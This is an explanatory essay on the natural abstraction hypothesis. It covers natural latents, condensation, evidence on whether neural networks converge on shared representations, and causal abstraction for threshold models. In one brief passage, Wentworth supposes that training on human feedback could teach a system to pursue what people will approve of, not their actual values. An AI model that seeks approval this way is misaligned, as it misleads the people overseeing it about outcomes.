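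More data may not stabilize an average if the data have heavy tails, meaning that a few extreme cases dominate the total. Wealth and pandemic death tolls are common examples. Two large samples can then have very different averages because one happened to include an extreme case. The average is therefore not redundant at realistic sample sizes, though it would be for people's heights.

The usual reply is to choose a better summary. For a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed model, one candidate is the tail index, which measures how quickly extreme values become rare. Suppose the index is 1.1 and the smallest possible value is 1. A thousand observations give the index to within about 3%. The true average is 11, but an index 3% higher would make it about 8.5, and one 3% lower would make it about 16. So different samples give similar estimates of the distribution's shape but leave its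 average very uncertain, which is a problem for any threshold stated in terms of an average.

### Stochastic latents and a repaired proof

Before 2025, Wentworth and Lorell mostly worked with a looser kind of redundancy. It requires only that, after seeing one part, an observer would learn nothing more about the latent from the other part:

I(Λ;X₂ | X₁) = 0 and I(Λ;X₁ | X₂) = 0

The observer may still be unsure of the latent's value. For example, someone who sees a fogged mirror learns roughly how cold it is. Noticing their goose pimples as well may add nothing, but they still don't know the exact temperature. Latents of this kind are called stochastic, and those that satisfy the stricter condition are deterministic. Wentworth and Lorell say their earlier paper was weaker because it used stochastic latents, which gave much less satisfying guarantees about translation.

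Stochastic latents remain useful because they are easier to find in data. A researcher can look for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. It would therefore help to know that a good deterministic latent exists wherever a good stochastic one does. This is easy to prove when both are exact. In the mirror example, we could replace the temperature with a single fact, whether it is cold enough for fog and goose pimples. Proving the approximate case took much longer.

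In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with errors at most nine times as large. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step, and nobody could repair it. The translation theorem was unaffected because it applies directly to deterministic latents.

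A year later, David Lorell's *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026) presented a new proof, which he produced over about a month with the help of large language models. It guarantees a deterministic latent D such that, for every latent V:

I(X₁;X₂ | D) + H(D | X₁) + H(D | X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁;X₂ | V) + I(V;X₁ | X₂) + I(V;X₂ | X₁)]

The constant C is 1771. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted the result. Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant to prove, but a reader who had independently written the conjecture in Lean confirmed that the proof covered his version too.

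Other readers, also using AI models, soon reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, and one reported an extension to any number of observables. Another result suggests that the constant can't go below about 1.95. A stronger version of the claim, which would have required the deterministic latent to have no more mediation error than the stochastic one, turned out to be false. Suppose a stochastic latent is blank 99% of the time and otherwise shows the reading on thermometer A. Its mediation error is just under 0.32 bits, and its redundancy error is less than 0.01. Any deterministic latent with a mediation error below 0.32 bits would have a redundancy error of at least 0.68.

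The size of the constant matters in practice. For Carol's coin, the errors of the exact bias as a stochastic latent add up to about 1 bit. Multiplying by 96 gives a bound of 96 bits, which is useless when the total error with no latent is only 3.9 bits. Yet dividing the share of heads into ten bands gives a total error of about 1.4 bits. Lorell's tests had suggested that the true constant is close to 2, and proving a constant near 2 would make the result much more informative about real data. The present proof also offers little insight, since Lorell considers it too ugly to write out in prose and hasn't studied its details closely.

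### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) approaches the same problem through the organisation of information. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025), a review of the theory, contrasts it with Claude Shannon's theory of coding. Shannon asked how to encode a message as briefly as possible when the reader will need all of it. Eisenstat considers a reader who will need only some of the information but doesn't yet know which. The aim is to sort the information into pieces so that, as Demski's *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) describes it, answering a typical question takes only a few of them.

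The torn ticket shows the difference. Suppose its number takes 20 bits to write down and the stains on each half take 5. An archivist expects questions about either half:

- If she compresses everything into one file, it takes 30 bits, but she has to read all 30 to describe one half.
- If she keeps a file for each half, she reads only 25 bits, but she has stored the number twice and uses 50 bits in total.
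- If she keeps one file for the number and one for each set of stains, she stores 30 bits and reads 25.

The last arrangement wastes nothing, and the file that both halves share contains the natural latent. In this case, the two theories lead to the same concept.

Eisenstat's theory is designed for many variables at once, with a separate latent for each group of variables that share information. "Mammal" could be a latent for dogs and cats together, while "dog" covers only the dogs. Natural latents need an extra layer of theory to represent such hierarchies, because each natural latent has to be redundant across all the parts under consideration.

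Eisenstat also proves what he calls an objectivity theorem, which *Elementary Condensation* summarises roughly as the claim that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on its concepts. As with natural latents, the agreement is conditional, and the condition can fail. The archivist, for example, can't organise the two thermometers without waste. Storing each reading in its own file takes 2 bits, though 1.68 would be enough for both. If she instead stores A's reading and whether B agrees with it, she uses only 1.68 bits but has to read all of them to find out what B shows. Nothing in the thermometers favours one arrangement over the other, so two sensible archivists could end up with different concepts.

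## Whether different minds and neural networks form the same concepts

The theorems about natural latents and condensation don't guarantee that minds meet their conditions, so the case for convergence rests on evidence from people and neural networks. That evidence is stronger for some versions of the claim than for others.

Chan, Lang and Jenner split the hypothesis into claims that can be true or false independently. The weakest is that most minds use summaries from the same limited set. One observer of a gear may track its rotation speed and another its temperature, but nobody tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom inside it.

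Natural summaries may also be roughly discrete, with gaps between one and the next. If a gear has speed ω and temperature T, someone could track a blend such as ω^α · T^β. Slight changes to α and β would produce endlessly many similar concepts, so two minds that used such blends might come close without ever matching. If natural summaries are discrete, minds would settle on speed and temperature instead. This would help explain why a few examples can teach a concept, because a learner who gets close would find no other natural concept nearby.

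The most ambitious claim of the hypothesis is that a general intelligence can learn every concept in the shared stock. Someone from a tropical island may have no concept of snow but would soon form one after seeing it. If this claim were false, people and AI systems could draw on the same stock and still have few concepts in common.

### Early evidence from neural networks

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, or neurons, that each output a number. A layer's representation of an input is the set of numbers it outputs for that input. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues reported that image networks of several designs all formed units that detect edges and curves. They used the name universality for the general claim that different networks form similar units, but described their own evidence as anecdotal. Edges are also an easy case, because an edge detector is close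 to the mathematically best way to encode a small patch of a photograph, and networks that share edge detectors could still represent more complex things, such as dogs, differently.

Other researchers found differences between networks. Li and colleagues (2015) found that some features appeared in one network but not in another of the same design. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found that copies of the language model BERT from different training runs generalised differently to new tasks.

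Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on group operations, a family of mathematical tasks that includes adding hours on a clock face. Networks with the same design that saw the data in the same order still learned different representations, and learned them in different sequences. In clock arithmetic, a network can turn each number into an angle on a dial, and many different dials give the right answer. When a task has several equally good solutions, networks can apparently learn different ones.

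Different networks can also learn to use the same patterns even when people don't use them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) altered images so that the only useful patterns left were too faint for people to notice. Networks of different designs trained on these images still classified ordinary photographs well. This supports convergence, at least among image networks, but counts against the claim that the shared summaries are human concepts.

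The evidence from single neurons is mixed. One neuron in CLIP, a network trained on images and text, responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". But a neuron in an image network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Since 2023, much of the debate has been about comparisons of whole representations.

### How to compare two networks

Researchers can't simply match up the neurons of two networks, because each network arranges them differently and a concept may involve many at once. They look instead at which inputs each network treats as similar. One measure of similarity is the inner product of two representations, which multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds up the results:

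K(i, j) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

Here f(xᵢ) is the network's representation of input i, and K is the network's kernel. Two networks with no neurons in common can have the same kernel.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is one of several ways to compare kernels. It uses only the inputs that each network places closest to a given input. Suppose the inputs are six pictures, of a spaniel, a poodle, a wolf, a cat, a bus and a lorry. The spaniel's two nearest neighbours are the poodle and the wolf in one network, and the poodle and the cat in another. The networks share one neighbour out of two, so the overlap for the spaniel is 50%. The final score is the average over all six pictures.

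Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities, including those between distant pairs such as the spaniel and the bus. Its scores range from 0 to 1.

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers feed the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of another, usually through a simple trained translation layer. If the combined network still performs well, the two representations are compatible up to that translation. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) stitched together a network trained to recognise objects and one trained to recognise places, and found that early layers were easier to exchange than later ones.

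### The platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, images and text are the shadows, and networks that learn from either come to represent the world that produced both.

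"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 image networks using nearest-neighbour overlap on photographs of places. The networks that did best on a range of other visual tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more.

Researchers compared image networks with language models by giving the image networks pictures from Wikipedia and the language models only the captions. They checked whether two pictures that were neighbours for an image network had captions that were neighbours for a language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of capable image networks.

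Huh and colleagues offer three explanations for why different networks might form similar representations. Fewer representations work for a network that must do many tasks, because each task rules some out. If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which narrows the possibilities further. However, the researchers note that touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour, so a network that learned only from touch might never fully match one that learned from images.

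The platonic hypothesis overlaps with Wentworth's convergence claim, but it concerns agreement between representations, whatever their size. Two networks can agree closely while each uses thousands of numbers to represent each picture, so these results don't show that the shared summary is small.

### What later tests found

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common. This is partly because of width, which is how many numbers each representation contains. Chance similarities add up as width increases. The table shows approximate scores for two sets of random noise with 1,000 inputs, calculated from simple assumptions like those in the paper.

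| Numbers per input | CKA | Overlap of ten nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Nearest-neighbour overlap barely suffers from this problem, because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours and the number of inputs.

Depth also inflates scores. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances to match by luck.

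Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the data. For example, they paired each picture with the caption of some other picture, recalculated the score, and repeated this many times. A real score counted only if it was higher than almost all the shuffled ones. If the reported score was the best match across all layers, they also took the best match across all layers in each shuffle.

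After this correction, the trend towards convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. Nearest-neighbour overlap between image networks and language models remained significant, but the distances between neighbours didn't match. Both kinds of model placed a spaniel close to a poodle, for instance, but at different distances.

This is good evidence for shared groupings, which are roughly what everyday nouns require, but weaker evidence for shared quantities. A clean threshold is set on an amount, such as a temperature or a transmission rate, so two minds could sort the world into the same categories and still not agree on the variable it depends on.

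Even the neighbour results depend on the size of the dataset. The original comparison between images and text used 1,024 pairs, and *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the trend weakens with a larger set. In a small set, a spaniel's nearest neighbours may be the only other dogs, so two networks will give the same neighbours if both can recognise a dog. With thousands of dogs, the networks must also represent the same dogs as most alike.

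However, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the link between capability and agreement persists in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Separately trained image and language networks could even agree more than models trained to match images with text. But they still agreed much less than two networks of the same kind, such as two image networks.

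Some of the similarity may come from the networks' design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Untrained models had an average similarity score (CKA) of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so a high score alone isn't evidence of shared learning. The lower score for trained models doesn't necessarily mean that training makes models represent the world more differently, because untrained networks may resemble each other only because none of them does much to transform its input. The trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input, before those that produce an answer, and on the hard problems where their reasoning failed.

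Researchers still disagree about what this evidence shows. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an older philosophical problem. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever an animal sees a horse, but also when it sees a cow on a dark night. The problem is what determines whether the state means "horse" or "horse or dimly lit cow". Similarity scores can't settle this, because two networks could share the state and get the same score under either meaning. The paper suggests looking at what a network uses its representations for.

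Nearly all of these networks learn from things people made. People choose what to photograph, and they write captions using human concepts. So a language model and an image network might agree because both have learned human habits of description, not because the world has only one good set of summaries.

Comparisons with brains have the same weakness. If brains and networks both approximate one underlying reality, then networks should resemble brains more closely when they are larger, have more varied training or handle several kinds of data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews the evidence for these three predictions. But even if all three hold, the resemblance could come from the training data, which was produced by people with the same kind of brain. A better test would use data that people neither selected nor described, such as raw sensor readings.

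According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have studied convergence in images and text but have hardly explored it in models that predict what happens after an action. This is the most important gap for understanding the spread of influence, because two networks could represent the same towns as similar yet predict different effects on those towns if a bank failed.

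### People, languages and cultures

Children's ability to learn a word from one or two examples is only weak evidence that minds in general form the same concepts, because people have very similar brains. Disagreement between people is stronger evidence against it, because if very similar brains in the same world form different concepts, very different minds probably will too.

A reader commenting on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* considered the strong form of the hypothesis mostly false, because languages, cultures and even academic fields divide up the world differently. Russian, for example, has separate everyday words for light and dark blue. Polynesian sailors developed concepts of navigation that modern sailors would find hard to follow, and vice versa.

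Some of these differences are superficial. Cultures have used metres, yards and cubits, but these all measure length, and the choice of unit doesn't change which of two trees is taller. Colour fits the hypothesis less well, because the spectrum is continuous and nothing in the light marks where one blue ends and another begins.

Other concepts are easy to learn but unlikely to arise independently. Hardly anyone would come up with the category of kosher animals just by studying animals, but someone who knows the rules can explain them to an outsider in a few minutes. Such cases count against the claim that minds will form the same concepts without being taught, though they are compatible with the weaker claim that general minds can learn each other's concepts.

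Some people who are both deaf and blind have learned to follow speech by placing a hand on the speaker's face and feeling the movements and vibrations. They still learn ordinary concepts, which suggests that those concepts don't depend on sight or hearing. But they usually learn from people who can see and hear, so they don't have to find the concepts on their own.

### Senses and goals

Critics of the hypothesis argue that shared concepts come mostly from similarities between observers. Suppose two otherwise identical systems explore the same world, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. Only the first is likely to form a concept of blue. A defender can reply that the second never received information about colour, but would then be conceding that a system's senses affect which concepts it forms.

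Goals can matter even when the senses are the same. In one thought experiment, two agents play on a grid of 36 pixels that starts out in a random pattern of black and white. Each agent can move around the grid and flip pixels:

- Agent A earns a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half.
- Agent B earns a point for every black pixel in the central four-by-four square and every white pixel around the edge.

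If A and B both have little memory, A will benefit from a concept of "top half" and B from a concept of "edge", but neither would benefit from the other's concept.

This shows that goals can shape concepts, but the grid is an unusual world. Its pixels start out independent, so they share no information for a natural latent to summarise, and the agents' goals are the only source of structure. If both agents played on the same grid, however, B would need the concept of "top half" to predict what A was about to do.

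A gas is a harder case for the critics. Suppose an observer cares only about where one particular molecule will be in an hour. Pressure gives no specific information about that molecule, but Wentworth replied that no other summary would do better, because chaos makes the molecule's position unpredictable without extremely precise measurements, whatever the observer's goal.

Wentworth agrees that natural summaries depend on what an observer can measure. He expects this to matter less for capable minds, because they can extend their senses. People can't see infrared light, but they built thermal cameras and now have concepts for what the cameras show. He also argues that many goals reward broad knowledge. In a game that reveals how to win only near the end, a good player spends the earlier part gathering resources and learning how things work.

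This reply depends on how many useful summaries there are. A gas in a box has three obvious ones, but a city has a vast number at many scales, from the wiring in one building to the movement of rents, and no mind can learn them all. Two minds could therefore learn different concepts even if each were able to learn any of them. Some concepts also depend on others, so a mind may need to learn a long series of them to understand a particular one. The world limits which summaries predict well, but it may still leave many to choose from.

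### What would count against the hypothesis

The hypothesis is hard to test because its supporters rarely specify which minds it covers. If two systems have different concepts, a supporter can attribute this to differences in their data, senses or goals, or to too little memory. Each explanation may be reasonable, but if the hypothesis applies only to systems that are alike in all these ways, it predicts very little.

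"Most minds" also allows exceptions. When Chan, Lang and Jenner asked Wentworth which systems he meant, his working answer was distributed systems produced by local selection pressures. This covers brains and neural networks, but leaves open what share of them must agree, and how closely.

Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem can't fail an experiment, since it is a piece of mathematics. What can fail is the claim that real data contain natural latents and that capable minds represent them in a usable form. Several results would count against this:

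- Two networks learn from the same data under the same limits on memory and predict equally well, but neither one's concepts can be translated into the other's.
- Networks use a continuous range of blends, such as speed multiplied by various powers of temperature. This would refute discreteness.
- A small change in an agent's goals produces a large change in its concepts. One proposed repair of the hypothesis predicts that only very different goals should have this effect.
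- Someone moves to a city, works on a laptop for ten hours a day and still has no concept of a laptop.

Under the hypothesis, a system could in principle do without natural summaries by simulating every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation or data. A system that predicted the world well with little computation and data, and without using anything like these summaries, would therefore be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

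The existing tests don't meet these standards. They show that capable networks trained on human data represent the same things as similar more often than chance would predict. They don't establish that the networks share a discrete set of concepts, or that the similarity would persist after a large change in data, senses or goals.

### Human values and what they are about

Human values are the concept that matters most to alignment researchers. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth estimated a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict the world would end up with "a simple embedding of human values". He meant that something inside the system would correspond to human values and have a simple form, though he expected it to be more complicated than the activity of one neuron and perhaps hard to recognise. His main evidence was that networks already had simple counterparts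 for concepts like "tree", sometimes in a single neuron. Trees, like values, are a messy product of evolution, but the concept of a tree still summarises the information that one tree provides about others far away.

In late 2021, he said the claim had been about the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about. He said the 70% covered both the natural abstraction hypothesis and the claim that these inputs are natural abstractions, and he raised it to at least 85%. The 2020 post does not distinguish the inputs from the values themselves, and its wording applies the 70% to the values. Both figures are personal judgements made before the tests of 2024 to 2026.

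Values can differ greatly from their inputs. Two people may mean the same thing by liberty but disagree about how much of it to give up for safety. Liberty is an input to their values, and the values include how much weight each gives it. Wentworth is less sure that the values themselves are natural abstractions, mainly because they differ so much between cultures.

In the 2020 post, Wentworth estimated a 10–20% chance that further training on human feedback would lead a system that already represented human values to adopt them. The system might instead learn what people will approve of, as in the example of the unreported genocide. He put the overall chance of achieving alignment this way at about 10%.

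Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher, is more pessimistic about concepts that depend on the mind that holds them. He wouldn't be surprised to find a recognisable concept of an electron inside an AI system, since electrons are part of the environment. But whether something is "easy to understand" depends partly on who is trying to understand it, and he thinks an AI system may have no equivalent of that concept. He also counts human values among the concepts that depend on the mind.

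## When a simplified causal model is valid

Even if people and AI systems share a concept, it may be the wrong one to act on. The definition of a natural latent uses only probabilities, and two systems with the same probabilities can respond differently to an intervention. Suppose one clerk writes a number on the left half of a ticket and copies it onto the right half, while another clerk stamps the number on both halves at once. In both cases the number is an exact natural latent. But altering a digit on the left half before the first clerk copies it also changes the right half, while altering the left half of the stamped ticket does not.

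Reliable probabilities are enough for forecasting with a threshold, but acting on one also requires a claim about interventions, such as that pushing a variable below its critical value will prevent an outcome. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a summary can support such claims. It maps a detailed causal model to a simpler one and requires both models to predict the same effects of interventions.

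### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose someone heats a gas and wants to know its new pressure. They could use a detailed model to simulate how heating changes the motion of every molecule, then calculate the pressure from the result. Or they could raise the temperature in a simple model that contains only temperature, pressure and volume. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, call the simple model an exact transformation of the detailed one if both routes give the same probabilities for every intervention under consideration.

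Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the requirement as:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left, someone makes intervention i in the detailed model L, runs it and summarises the result with the function τ. On the right, they use ω to translate the intervention into simple terms, then run the simple model H with it. This is called a commuting condition because the result must be the same whether they intervene before or after simplifying. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) extends this idea to a framework built from probabilities instead of equations.

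*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates the condition with a vote on a proposition. A campaign can air either, both or neither of two advertisements to 99 voters, who fall into three groups of 33. Voters in the same group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The detailed model tracks every vote, while the simple one tracks only each group's total and whether the proposition passes. Suppose the detailed model predicts that an advertisement will produce 25, 14 and 12 votes in favour from the three groups. The simple model must give the same totals, so the proposition passes with 51 votes.

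This election has a sharp threshold at 50 votes. The total is a valid cause of the result because every vote counts equally.

### Why total cholesterol has no single effect

Blood carries cholesterol in two forms. LDL raises the risk of heart disease, and the standard account is that HDL lowers it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's risk is 10%, that each extra unit of LDL adds 0.2 percentage points and that each extra unit of HDL removes 0.3. Three diets each raise total cholesterol by 10 units:

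| Diet | Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in total | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | 0 | +10 | 12% |
| B | 0 | +10 | +10 | 7% |
| C | +6 | +4 | +10 | 10% |

The three diets give three different risks if we intervene first and then summarise, but summarising first turns them all into the same intervention, "raise the total by 10", for which the simple model can give only one risk. The total therefore has no single causal effect. *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation* (Weinberger, Williams and Woodward 2023) calls such a cause ambiguous, citing Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. It points out that experiments on the total can reveal the problem even if nobody yet has a more detailed theory.

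According to Rubenstein and colleagues, early trials assigned patients to diets that changed their total cholesterol, and some found that a higher total caused heart disease while others found that it prevented the disease. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) reports that studies using total cholesterol still often conflict.

Total cholesterol can still be a good predictor. Suppose people in one town eat similar food, so that anyone with 10 more units of total cholesterol has 8 more of LDL and 2 more of HDL. Their risk is then 1 percentage point higher, and a doctor could set a threshold on the total to identify the people most likely to fall ill. But a drug that raised only HDL would push some patients over that threshold while lowering their risk.

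A single number can still summarize the components if it weights each one by its effect. Here, a given change in 0.2 × LDL − 0.3 × HDL has the same effect on heart disease whichever component produces it. Finding those weights takes experiments, and another disease would probably need different weights. This limits how useful the natural abstraction hypothesis can be, since a natural summary is supposed to help with many questions.

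For a simplified causal model to be valid in general, all detailed states with the same summary must have the same effects. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) calls this the abstract invariance condition and tries to relax it. One way to avoid the condition is to average over the mixtures of LDL and HDL found in a population, but the result then differs between populations.

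### When averages and equilibria are valid

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that an average can be a valid cause in a linear model if every component has the same total effect. Suppose Ana and Ben post messages that three listeners read. One post from Ana raises one listener's support for a policy by 3 points and doesn't affect the others. One post from Ben raises all three listeners' support by 1 point. Each post adds 3 points in total, so the average number of posts determines average support, regardless of who writes them.

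If Ben's posts had the same effect on 30 listeners, it would matter a lot who posted. So average activity is unlikely to be a valid cause on a social network where a few people have most of the followers. This is an inference from the theorem, which covers only linear effects.

The same paper shows that a model of a system's final state can be a valid abstraction of the process that leads to it. The proof assumes that disturbances shrink over time. For example, suppose a quantity starts at zero and each day equals 0.9 times its previous value, plus 1. It settles at 10, and a simple model can leave out the steps that led there. If the factor is 1.1 instead, the quantity grows without limit, so it has no final state.

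The simple model stops being valid when the factor reaches 1, which is also where the behaviour changes. Rubenstein and colleagues don't discuss thresholds, but the example suggests that a summary fitted to a stable system may fail when it is needed to predict a transition.

### How strict the condition should be

Beckers and Halpern objected that exact transformations are too easy to find. In one of their examples, restated here with a switch and a lamp, the first model has a switch that controls the lamp, and the only permitted intervention is to set the switch. In the second model, the switch and lamp are unconnected, and the only permitted intervention is to turn both on or both off. If "set the switch" translates as "set both", each model is an exact transformation of the other, even though the switch controls the lamp only in the first.

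Their remedy is to let the summary determine how interventions translate. They also require the two routes to agree under all background conditions, so that a convenient choice of probabilities can't hide a difference. In the version they expect to be most useful, constructive abstraction, the modeller sorts the detailed variables into separate clusters, possibly discarding some, and summarises each cluster with one simple variable.

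Even a good summary is valid only for a stated set of interventions, and the same must hold for any threshold based on it. An object's speed, height and mass determine its kinetic and potential energy, but setting only the mass fixes neither energy. Beckers and Halpern therefore allow only interventions that set all three quantities. In the election, forcing one person to vote yes doesn't fix the group's total, so it has no counterpart in the simple model.

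Causal abstraction also depends on which variables the modeller starts from. Geiger, Harding and Icard show that any one-to-one relabelling of a system's variables satisfies the commuting condition if the modeller also allows the corresponding complicated interventions. Causal abstraction therefore requires a prior view about which interventions are simple, much as natural latents require agreement about how to divide the world into parts.

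Causal graphs can also mislead when one variable is a summary of others. Total cholesterol is calculated from LDL and HDL, so anyone who knows the total and LDL also knows HDL. Measuring HDL then adds nothing to their forecast of heart disease, even though an arrow from HDL to heart disease suggests that it should.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues (2024) designed factored space models to handle such cases. These models start from independent factors that together determine every other variable, including those calculated from other variables. In the simplest case, two variables are structurally independent if no factor affects both. If LDL and HDL each depend on their own factor, they are structurally independent, but total cholesterol depends on both factors and so isn't structurally independent of either. The main theorem extends this idea to independence given a third variable, and states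 that structural independence is equivalent to statistical independence under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. A factored space model can describe the total and its components together, but it doesn't make the total a valid cause of heart disease.

### Approximate abstractions and neural networks

Few real summaries satisfy the commuting condition exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) extends the theory to simple models whose predictions are only approximately correct. Its main example is El Niño, a climate pattern with unusually warm water in the equatorial Pacific. In 2016, Chalupka and colleagues used an algorithm to learn a simple causal model from wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points on a map. The model had one variable for wind and one for temperature, and one state of the temperature variable matched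 what climate scientists would call El Niño.

This result modestly supports the claim that human concepts are natural summaries, because an algorithm found a category that people already used. But the researchers had already chosen the region and the two kinds of measurement, and the model's predictions were only approximate.

Neural networks allow more precise tests, because researchers can observe and change every number inside them. Researchers often train a second, simpler model, called a probe, to read a concept from a network's internal state. Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023) warn in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* that a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept. Similarity scores between networks, the main evidence for convergence, have the same limitation.

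They recommend interchange interventions instead. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the values it had on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the simple model predicts.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a small network that can be worked out by hand. The network takes two pairs of binary digits and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the digits match in both pairs or in neither. Two of its units calculate max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are equal only when the digits in the first pair match. The simple model replaces these two units with one variable for whether the first pair matches.

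For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "different". If we replace the two units' values with those from an input that starts 1, 0, neither pair appears to match, so the simple model predicts that the answer will change to "alike", and the network's output does. In a larger network, researchers can report the percentage of such replacements for which the prediction is right. A score of 90% would mean that the simple model is a useful but imperfect account of how the network works.

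### Closure

Closure requires that coarse variables predict their own future without the discarded detail. Without closure, a summary can have clear effects today and still be useless for predicting next month.

Suppose a fish farm has two ponds, and the number of fish grows by 3% a month in pond A and shrinks by 1% a month in pond B. Someone who knows only that the farm has 1,000 fish can't predict next month's total, which will be 1,030 if they are all in A and 990 if they are all in B. But if the fish spread out evenly between the ponds every month, the total grows by 1% a month. The total is then closed, meaning that this month's total is enough to predict next month's.

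Mixing also makes interventions less ambiguous. If the ponds are separate, 100 extra fish become about 143 after a year in pond A but only 89 in pond B. If the fish mix every month, the choice of pond changes the result by only about 4%.

Fluid flow is the best-known success of simplified causal models. The Navier–Stokes equations predict it from coarse variables such as density and velocity at each point, without tracking molecules. In ordinary air, a molecule travels less than a tenth of a micron between collisions, so collisions quickly randomise the molecular detail in even a tiny region. The equations fail in very thin gases, where molecules travel much further between collisions.

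Weinberger and colleagues describe the Navier–Stokes equations as an effective theory, meaning they are accurate over a limited range of scales and depend only weakly on what happens at finer scales. This is why engineers can use the same equations for air and water, with different values for properties such as viscosity. With such a theory, a threshold found in one material has a good chance of holding for another.

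Closure and the commuting condition are separate requirements, because closure may hold only while nobody interferes. If the farmer moves all the fish into pond A every month, the total grows by 3% a month instead of 1%, even though the move itself doesn't add or remove fish.

### What makes causal reasoning work

Weinberger, Williams and Woodward identify several features of the world that make causal reasoning possible:

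- Many variables are statistically independent. Without this, nobody could assign patients to treatments at random.
- People can often change one variable without also changing other causes of the same outcome. Sometimes nature does it for them.
- Many systems are modular, so changing one causal relation leaves the others intact. For example, a biologist can learn more easily from disabling a gene if the rest of the gene network continues to work as before.
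- The way a cause acts often doesn't depend on how common the cause is.
- Large-scale behaviour often depends very little on small-scale detail.

Part of their explanation resembles Wentworth's argument about information at a distance. Gravity and electromagnetic forces weaken with distance, most large objects are electrically neutral, and collisions soon destroy the correlations between molecules. Using coarse variables also removes slight correlations. Gravity may make the exact positions of the atoms in a coffee cup depend slightly on where its owner is sitting, but the correlation disappears if those positions are rounded to ten decimal places.

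Simplified causal models are not guaranteed to work. The physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff imagined a world in which modelling a bulldozer required the right theory of quarks. Weinberger and colleagues argue that science would be impossible if enough of nature worked that way. They also accept that causal analysis may not work for some real systems, such as a gene network that reorganises itself differently depending on which gene a biologist disables.

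Their main evidence is the success of causal methods and direct observation that the conditions often hold. This is convincing for medicine and engineering, but it doesn't show how often the conditions hold in societies. Modularity looks especially doubtful where people respond to the rules. If a regulator announces that it will intervene in any bank whose debts exceed a certain level, banks may move debts off their books, and recorded debt may no longer predict failure as it did before.

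### What a threshold needs from causal structure

A threshold model has to meet a weaker requirement than a full causal abstraction in one respect, because it only has to predict which side of the critical value the system will end up on. Two policies that set the control parameter to the same value may differ in many other effects, as long as both lead to the same side.

Philosophers call a cause proportional if it is described in about as much detail as its effect. *Constructing causal stories* (Shin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a light switch, which has two positions and suits a bulb that is either on or off. A sharp threshold can make a very coarse description proportional. If a proposition needs 50 votes to pass, "at least 50 votes" is as informative as the exact count for someone who wants to know only whether it passed.

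Shin and colleagues also ran three experiments on how people simplify. Participants forgot or misremembered details that hadn't mattered to their goal, and they were unsure what would happen in new situations where those details did matter. Relying on a threshold carries the same risk. For example, someone who has learned to watch only total cholesterol may not have the measurements they need when a drug changes LDL and HDL separately.

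A threshold carries over to other systems only if the causal relation is also stable, meaning that it depends little on background conditions. The doctor's danger line for total cholesterol isn't stable, because it depends on the town's usual diet. Discovering this would take an intervention that changed the mixture, or data from a town with a different mixture. Observing more people in the same town wouldn't reveal it.

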